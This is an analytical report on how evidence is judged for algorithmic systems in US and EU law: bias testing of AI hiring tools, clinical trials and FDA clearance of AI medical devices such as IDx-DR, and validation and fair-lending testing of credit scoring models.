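Bias benchmarks for language models, such as BBQ, are weak evidence about selection rates. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum et al.) compared standard bias tests with more realistic tasks, including writing bedtime stories. The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as chance would predict.

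Tests closer to hiring are more informative. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had language models match CVs to job descriptions and varied the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of comparisons and women's names in 11.1%. This is good evidence that names affect the models' scores, but it doesn't establish a disparate impact at any employer, which would depend on the employer's applicants, the settings it uses and what recruiters do with the scores.

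Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 compare groups' selection rates or scores, but few employers publish these audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so published audits probably give too favourable a picture.

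Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but enforcement has been weak. The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

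California treats bias testing as evidence without making it a defence in its own right. Under state rules in force since October 2025, courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. This is sensible because careful testing followed by correction helps the employer, while ignoring a problem that a test revealed, or not testing at all, can count against it.

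### US law at the end of 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* describes an EEOC enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination instead.

The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, but the EEOC is close to withdrawing them, and the proposed withdrawal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's official support for the four-fifths rule but would not change the three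 steps in Title VII. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). This will leave less data for finding disparities.

A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule of 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, removed disparate impact from the bureau's regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* gives consistency with the statute as the reason. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the change, the rule still forbids lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies with intent to discriminate. Under the rule, a poor approval ratio is no longer enough to establish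 a violation, although it may help to prove intent.

At least two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., arguing that the rule conflicts with the statute and that the CFPB failed to respond properly to comments. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Even if the rule survives, courts can interpret the statute for themselves. Disparate-impact claims over mortgages also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, and NCLC lists several states whose laws may cover other loans.

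The FTC followed on 7 August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context but will continue to pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

Some states are moving the other way. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills. But Colorado has retreated from its 2024 AI law, which would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

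Private lawsuits therefore matter more. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a software vendor instead of the usual defendant, the employer. In 2024, the judge let them argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse class actions on race, sex, age and disability. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

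Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. Comparing older and younger applicants' selection rates with the feature on and off would be much better. But the data obtained for the case contain no ages, so the applicants' expert could not analyse the age claim. A Local Law 144 audit wouldn't have helped, because those audits don't cover age.

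## Clinical evidence for AI medical devices

Medical device law can require a controlled study of a product before it goes on sale. A regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides from the results whether to allow the sale. Discrimination law doesn't require an employer to run such a study before using a hiring model on real applicants.

### What the FDA accepts as evidence

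The FDA must decide whether there is "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines both terms. A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate instructions and warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its target population. The rule dates from 1978 and still appears in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the Code.

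Neither definition contains a number, but the rule is fairly strict about the kind of evidence. A manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". This includes well-controlled investigations, studies with weaker controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant experience with a device already on sale. Evidence of effectiveness must come mainly from well-controlled investigations unless the FDA accepts other evidence as sufficient. Such an investigation needs a clear objective, a way of choosing subjects that limits bias, a comparison with a control, and a standardised device.

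Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions can't establish that a device works, though the FDA may use them to identify devices of questionable safety. The manufacturer must ensure that adequate evidence exists and provide it to the FDA.

### Approval and clearance

High-risk devices need premarket approval, which the FDA grants based on evidence about the device itself. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which also requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Most AI devices take a third route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device is then in the same risk class as the predicate and must meet the same requirements, according to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014).

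Clearance therefore rests partly on evidence about another product. If the evidence for the predicate was thin, the new device can be cleared with the same gap and then serve as the predicate for the next one, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) points out. A hospital that buys an "FDA-cleared" AI tool knows that the tool resembles an earlier product, but not whether either has been tested on patients.

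### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The authorisation covers only its use by healthcare providers to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one camera, the Topcon NW400.

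*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices across the US enrolled 900 people who matched the intended use. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected an image for poor quality, staff took another, using eye drops if necessary.

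The trial scored the software against a reference standard based on better images than those the software analysed. A certified photographer took stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with a scan that can reveal swelling at its centre. Three experienced readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

IDx, the developer, paid for the trial. To keep IDx from influencing the outcome, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final. Developers of hiring models usually test their own products without such a barrier.

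Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures and 819 of those entered the main analysis. Of the other 73 who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete reference grading, and the software couldn't get good enough images of 33. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. For each measure, the investigators had set in advance a minimum that the results had to exceed with statistical significance and a higher performance goal.

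| Measure | Minimum | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The results in the table differ slightly from these raw shares because they come from a statistical model. The model also corrects specificity because the investigators recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to find enough people with the disease.

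Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system "robustly exceeded" its goals, which is right for specificity but generous for sensitivity. The estimate of 87.2% is above 85%, but the interval starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could well be 83%. The software would have had to flag about 180 of the 198 for the whole interval to be above 85%. The trial did firmly rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less, which was the formal test.

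The missing participants make little difference. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a reference grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the minimum. Ten of the 33 people with unusable images had the disease. Counting them as missed would lower the raw sensitivity to 83%, although the instructions say to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

### From 87% to a legal finding

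A sensitivity of 87% means the test misses about one in eight people with the disease. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the people it misses. The FDA reasoned in its decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could still catch a missed case. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. The same sensitivity might be unacceptable in a test for heart attacks, because a missed patient may die before being tested again.

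The finding came with conditions, called special controls, that apply to every later device of the same type. Manufacturers must provide clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, and must train users and warn them about the device's limits. In November 2022, the FDA cleared a rival product, AEYE-DS, in this category, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. Special controls allow the FDA to require clinical data even for devices it clears based on their similarity to an earlier one.

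The trial also shows that laboratory scores can be misleading. The share of missed cases was about four times as high in the clinics as on a laboratory dataset, where an almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less experienced photographers and a more demanding reference standard in the trial. They also think that enrolling patients as they came, rather than using a ready-made set of images, reduced bias.

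### What the trial left open

The trial compared two sets of images from the same visit and didn't follow patients afterwards, so it didn't measure whether IDx-DR prevents vision loss. The case for a health benefit relies on other research showing that early detection and treatment of retinopathy prevent blindness, and on patients with a positive result seeing a specialist. That may not happen everywhere, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended.

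Some groups in the trial were too small to support firm conclusions. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but the analysis included only 12 Asian participants, perhaps three of whom had the disease. IDx-DR could be much less sensitive for Asian patients without this trial detecting it. The software was also not a test for other eye conditions. It flagged five of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

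The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common the disease is among a clinic's patients. In the trial, about a quarter of participants had the disease, and 73% of the people IDx-DR flagged had it. In a practice where only 10% of patients have it, about half of the positive results would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

A device's measured sensitivity can depend on how the disease is defined. A review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes a study of IDx-DR on images from Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the images by one set of criteria and 68% when they used another. A developer could truthfully advertise either figure, so a claim about sensitivity means little unless it specifies the reference standard.

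### How much evidence other AI devices have

Few AI devices have a trial like this one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the FDA's public documents for all 903 AI devices on the agency's list up to August 2024. Of these, 877 came through 510(k) clearance, 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

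| Public evidence | Devices |
|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 of 903 |
| Explicit statement that there was no clinical study | 218 of 903 |
| No information either way | 180 of 903 |
| **Among the 505 with a study** | |
| Study design missing | 259 |
| Retrospective (used existing data) | 193 |
| Prospective, not randomised | 41 |
| Randomised | 12 |
| Results by sex | 145 |
| Results by age group | 117 |

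Only 53 of the 903 devices (about 6%) had a study described as prospective or randomised in the public documents, and only 183 had a published sensitivity. The FDA may have seen more in the confidential files, so a study design missing from the public documents doesn't prove that the FDA cleared the device without knowing the design. But hospitals have to choose products from the public record, and for most devices they can't tell from it whether the results apply to their own patients.

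Manufacturers can reasonably argue that some of these products do not need a randomised trial. Section 860.7 allows the evidence to vary with the device, its warnings and past experience with it. If software only measures the volume of an organ on a scan and a radiologist checks every outline, comparing its measurements with those of experts on stored scans may be enough. A randomised trial of every such tool would be expensive and would probably reveal little.

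The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This concern is fair, but it doesn't justify omitting the study design or the patients' ages, which the manufacturer of a tested device already knows. The IDx-DR trial enrolled its patients in about seven months, so a prospective study of a diagnostic test needn't take years.

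### Recalls and missing studies

If clinical studies catch faults before sale, devices sold without such studies should fail more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

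A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which had been recalled. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After accounting for many other features, Ren and colleagues estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical device at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlapped heavily.

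They still conclude that missing information about clinical studies is associated with a higher risk of recall. They estimate that it multiplies the recall rate by 1.39, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so it includes the possibility of no effect. They counted a factor as raising the risk if the probability that it did so was at least 80%, a much lower threshold than usual.

Hardware seems to matter more. Products that combine software with a physical device had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software alone, and the interval for that ratio excluded 1. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for whether a product included hardware, so part of their result may come from scanners and other machines that lack clinical studies and also break down more often.

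Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a diagnostic device is accurate. A company that monitors its product closely may find more faults and issue more recalls than a careless one. Together, the two studies give some reason to suspect that untested devices fail more often, but they don't show that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective testing or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Expiring clearances would partly address the objection about cost, because the manufacturer could earn money from the device while collecting the data.

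### Approving updates in advance

Developers usually want to improve an AI device after its trial. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it accepted a protocol defining which changes were large enough to need a new submission. A predetermined change control plan goes further and lets the manufacturer make specified significant changes without a new submission. The FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly gave it that power, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

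The FDA's final guidance on these plans dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the plans are available for all three routes to market. A plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye test might plan to retrain its software for a second camera. It would commit to testing the new version on 300 patients with the disease and releasing it only if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was above 82%. If the new version passed, the company could release it without asking the FDA again.

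The FDA approves the test and the pass mark in advance, but the manufacturer judges the results. The plan should require fresh test data for each new version, for the same reason that a search for the fairest hiring model needs fresh data. It should also compare every update with the version from the original trial. If each update could be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule.

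In January 2025, the FDA published a broader draft guidance on AI devices, covering them from design to monitoring. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described it as a draft in May 2026.

### Monitoring after sale

Software can become less accurate without any update, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. The FDA learns about problems in use mainly from a database of incident reports, which are mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for clinicians. Ren and colleagues searched this database and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in Europe, and found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

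Missed diagnoses are especially unlikely to appear in incident reports. When IDx-DR clears a patient who has retinopathy, nobody refers that patient to a specialist who could discover the mistake. The patient may lose some sight years later, and by then few people would connect the loss with the test. To measure sensitivity in use, someone has to examine a sample of the patients the software cleared, which costs money and requires their cooperation.

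### Generative AI

Systems that write free text are harder to test than IDx-DR, which gives one of two answers or asks for better images. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices the month before. The paper isn't draft guidance, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect.

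The paper's main idea is to assess these devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a device would first be tested on benchmarks for safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, meaning whether it performs well across the conditions it is likely to meet. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in clinical or realistic conditions. Benchmark results for the underlying general-purpose model probably wouldn't be enough, because prompts, filters and the user interface affect how the finished device behaves. The FDA is therefore considering a limited role for benchmarks, similar to their role in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

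Clinical confirmation wouldn't always require a trial. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the other options in the paper, including tests on past patients' data and "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care without influencing it. Lenz considers these methods reasonable but criticises the paper for not discussing how manufacturers should set their acceptance criteria. This is a serious gap, because the IDx-DR trial was persuasive largely for having fixed figures to beat, and the equivalent of 75% sensitivity is much less obvious for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

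The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might, for example, repeat benchmarks on a schedule or have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

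### Clinical evaluation in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device. Under Article 61, the manufacturer must specify and justify how much clinical evidence its device needs, and use clinical data to show that the device meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements. The data can come from the manufacturer's own studies, from published research or from an equivalent device. To rely on an equivalent device, the manufacturer needs sufficient access to that device's data, which a competitor may have no reason to give.

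EU guidance from 2020 divides the evaluation of medical software into three parts. For an eye test like IDx-DR, the manufacturer would show that the signs it looks for indicate retinopathy, that the software processes images correctly and reliably, and that its results are accurate for the intended patients. A benchmark of stored images mostly addresses the second part. The manufacturer must also keep updating the evaluation with data from actual use.

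In Europe, a notified body must assess most diagnostic software before it is sold. IDx-DR has European approval as a class IIa device, the lower of the two medium-risk classes, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026). Europe has no public list of approved AI devices like the FDA's, as Windecker and colleagues point out, so it is hard to say whether European practice is better than American.

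AI devices that need a notified body also count as high-risk under the AI Act, and the Act's requirements for them start to apply in August 2028. The manufacturer can combine the documents for both laws, but good clinical data won't satisfy all of the Act's requirements. A trial like IDx-DR's is strong evidence of accuracy under Article 15, but it can't show that the manufacturer examined its training data for bias, as Article 10 requires. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements don't apply directly. If that proposal becomes law, the clinical evaluation will make up more of the evidence of compliance.

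## Validation of credit scoring models

Lenders usually validate their own credit scoring models, without a final regulatory decision like the FDA's. In the United States, the result still has a direct legal effect, because it determines whether the model may consider an applicant's age.

### Regulation B's definition of a sound system

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It makes an exception for age if the lender uses an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system". The definition in section 1002.2(p), reproduced by the CFPB, has four conditions:

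1. The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. The system's purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
3. The developer used accepted statistical principles and methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it as necessary to keep it predictive.

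Regulation B doesn't say how often lenders must revalidate a credit scoring system. The CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* requires them to do it often enough to meet recognised professional standards, and suggests two checks. A lender can look at how many borrowers in each score band fall behind on payments, or at whether new applicants still resemble the people it used to validate the system. The second check is faster because the lender needn't wait for loans to go bad, but a change in applicants doesn't show that the predictions have become worse.

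A lender may buy its system from a vendor, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. A system that fails this validation is no longer sound "for that creditor", although it may still be sound for another lender.

A lender with a sound system can award points for age directly, but the CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires that applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a lender's data justify 5 points for applicants under 30, 20 for those aged 50 to 61, and 15 for those aged 62 or over. The lender must give the oldest group 20 points as well. If its data justified 25 points for that group, it would have to give them 25.

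A system that fails any of the four conditions counts as a "judgmental system", even if it is fully automatic. The lender may then consider age only to assess something else about the applicant, such as whether someone near retirement will have enough income to finish repaying the loan. A lender breaks the law if it keeps awarding points for age after its system fails revalidation.

Statistical evidence can do much to prove that a credit scoring system is sound, but soundness is a narrow legal conclusion. Regulation B sets no minimum accuracy, so someone still has to judge whether the validation was good enough. Even a sound system can't use race or sex as a variable, however well they predict default. Proving soundness also doesn't prove that the remaining variables are fair. The commentary used to include a warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged for their effects,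 but the CFPB deleted it when it ended disparate impact under Regulation B.

A federal rule in the eCFR sets up a process for validating and approving the third-party credit score models that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large buyers of US mortgages, require when they buy loans.

### The banking agencies' guidance

Regulation B refers to accepted statistical methods without describing them. Bank supervisors have described good practice in more detail, originally in a 2011 document called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It divides validation into three parts:

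| Part | What the bank examines | Example for a credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The model's design, assumptions and data, and the developer's own tests | Do the data include a recession? |
| Outcomes analysis | How the model's outputs compare with what later happened | Did 2% of a grade default, as predicted? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change | Has a new advertising campaign attracted riskier applicants? |

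The first part can reveal problems that outcomes don't yet show. A mortgage model built on data from years of rising house prices may predict defaults well until prices fall.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get the model changed. These experts may work for the bank, but the standard is still stricter than the AI Act's internal control for hiring tools.

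Banks often buy models without getting the code or the training data. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) says that a bank should still understand a vendor's model and compare its predictions with outcomes, so a vendor's certificate would not be enough.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it without checking whether its model treats applicants fairly. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 guidance that the agency had used to examine national banks' credit scoring models.

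SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other machine learning models, including most credit scoring models. If a bank uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements and feeds the summaries into a conventional scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model.

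The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. It argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their AI agents, and warns that errors can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input.

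One reasonable argument for treating generative AI separately is that outcomes analysis needs a definite prediction to compare with an event, and a chatbot's answer often contains none. But this doesn't explain why the agencies also left generative AI out of their advice on effective challenge and monitoring, which banks could apply to almost any system. In April, the agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

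### Back-testing a default rate

A back-test compares past predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank puts 1,000 loans in a grade with a predicted default rate of 2% for the coming year. It expects 20 defaults but gets 30. If the prediction was right and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults X follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least 30 is

P(X ≥ 30) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 30 to 1,000

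C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans out of 1,000. The result is about 2.1%, so chance alone would rarely produce this many defaults.

The European Central Bank (ECB) requires the large banks it supervises to report validation results for all their approved internal models, according to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024). For default rates, it uses the Jeffreys test, which starts from a standard assumption about how likely each possible true rate is and updates it with the data. After D defaults among N loans, the true rate has a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The test calculates the probability that the true rate is no higher than the predicted one:

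P(Beta(30.5, 970.5) ≤ 0.02) ≈ 1.6%

The two results are close but mean different things. The binomial test gives the probability of at least this many defaults if the prediction is right, while the Jeffreys test gives the probability that the true rate is 2% or less, given the defaults and the starting assumption. The grade fails both tests at a 5% threshold but passes both at 1%.

Both tests assume independent defaults, but in a recession many borrowers lose their jobs at once. If the true default rate is 1.5% in four years out of five and 4% in the fifth, a recession year, the long-run average is 2%. The probability of at least 30 defaults is about 96% in a recession year and close to zero in any other, so it is about 19% for a year chosen at random. Thirty defaults in a single year are therefore only weak evidence that the long-run prediction is wrong.

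The bank needs data from more years, because more loans wouldn't solve this problem. With 100,000 loans, a recession year would produce about 4,000 defaults, and both tests would almost certainly reject a correct long-run average. Even 20 years of data may include only a few recessions.

A default prediction that is too low can also pass a test in a good year. If a grade's default rate is 2% in normal years and 7% in one year out of five, its long-run average is 3%, but a prediction of 2% will pass the test in most normal years. A bank therefore has to specify whether its 2% is a forecast for the coming year or a long-run average. If a recession produces 30 defaults, 2% was too low as a forecast for that year but may still be right as a long-run average.

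### Applicants who never got a loan

Regulation B's first condition refers to creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, but a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it lent to, whom it chose because they looked safe. A back-test on those records can show that a model approved people who couldn't repay, but not that it rejected people who would have repaid.

Lenders try to fill this gap with reject inference, a group of methods for estimating how rejected applicants would have performed. In one simple method, the lender trains a model on the borrowers, uses it to predict the rejected applicants' outcomes and adds those predictions to the data. This makes the dataset larger but adds no information about how the rejected applicants would have performed.

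Another method gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. It can work well if the lender's records contain everything relevant that influenced its decisions and the lender accepted some applicants of every kind. For example, if the lender rejected many low-income applicants only because of their income, the low-income borrowers it accepted can stand in for them.

Reweighting fails when the lender relied on information it didn't record. Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply, and loan officers accept the 200 who mention substantial savings but don't record those savings. Eight of the 200 default, a rate of 4%. Reweighting would predict 32 defaults among the other 800, but if savings matter, the true number could easily be 120. Without further assumptions, the lender can conclude from the data only that between 8 and 808 of the 1,000 applicants would have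 defaulted.

If rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere, the lender can use credit records to see whether they repaid, though the terms may have differed. The best evidence comes from lending to a random sample of people the model would reject. If the lender accepted 100 of 800 such applicants at random and 15 defaulted, it could estimate the default rate for the whole group at 15%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 23%. However, the lender has to pay for the extra defaults.

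### Earnest and the failure to test

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that this failure was itself part of an unfair business practice. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

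According to the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended until September 2017. The state alleged that this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Such a variable may well help to predict defaults, so a lender could successfully validate its model without noticing the disparity.

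The state also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate earlier decisions that relied on arbitrary human choices. Testing such a model against those decisions has the same flaw as testing a hiring tool against recruiters' past choices.

Earnest's written policies would have been poor evidence of what it did. One policy required the compliance officer to receive a certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but according to the state, the officer never received one.

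Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year and after events such as a model update. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For every application, it must also keep the inputs, the prediction and the decision, along with the repayment history if the applicant took the loan. An investigator could use these records to establish which model was used for a decision and how accurate its predictions were. But the settlement sets no minimum ratio for the fairness tests and states that it is not an approval of Earnest's practices.

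### Upstart and the meaning of comparable accuracy

Upstart gave its monitor, Relman Colfax, unusually good access to its model. Two advocacy groups had raised concerns about the lender's use of applicants' education, and in December 2020 they and Upstart agreed to the monitoring privately rather than through an enforcement action.

The monitor found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. It also identified an alternative model that would have reduced the gap, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how to decide whether an alternative model is accurate enough.

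Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) explains how the monitor judged whether an alternative model performed well enough for Upstart's business. Upstart divides its data into parts, trains the model on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The monitor used the variation in error between parts to calculate that the model's average error was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. It accepted any alternative whose error fell within this range.

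Upstart instead compares two models on the same parts of the data and tests whether the difference between them is reliably above zero. If an alternative's error were 10 to 14 points higher in each of 15 comparisons, Upstart would conclude that the alternative is less accurate. The monitor would accept it because its average error is only about 12 points higher.

Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because it compares the models on the same borrowers and much of the random variation cancels out. But a difference can be reliable and still too small to matter. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warns in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model, and that their testing could become "window-dressing".

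The monitor's method also has a weakness, because the range depends partly on how much data the lender has. A lender with few loans would have a wide range and might have to accept a much less accurate model, while a large lender could reject almost any alternative. It seems better to set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, as some lenders do. If a lender's routine monitoring policy tolerates a 5% drop in accuracy before a model is rebuilt, the lender has little basis for rejecting a fairer model over a 3% drop.

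Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, also looked for close proxies, variables that predict default solely or largely because they correlate with a characteristic such as race. It found no evidence of any, but it tested each input separately, so it couldn't detect whether the model combined several inputs into a proxy. Such a test is also poor evidence of a lender's intention, which now determines whether Regulation B forbids a proxy. Relman Colfax drew no conclusion about whether Upstart complied with the law.

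### Explaining an individual score

Validation shows how well a model predicts across many people, but some duties concern a single applicant. A US lender that rejects an application must give specific reasons, and even a perfect back-test would not show that it gave the real ones. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that employees at Earnest chose the reasons from a menu that at times left out educational variables the models used, and that they picked another reason when the real one was missing.

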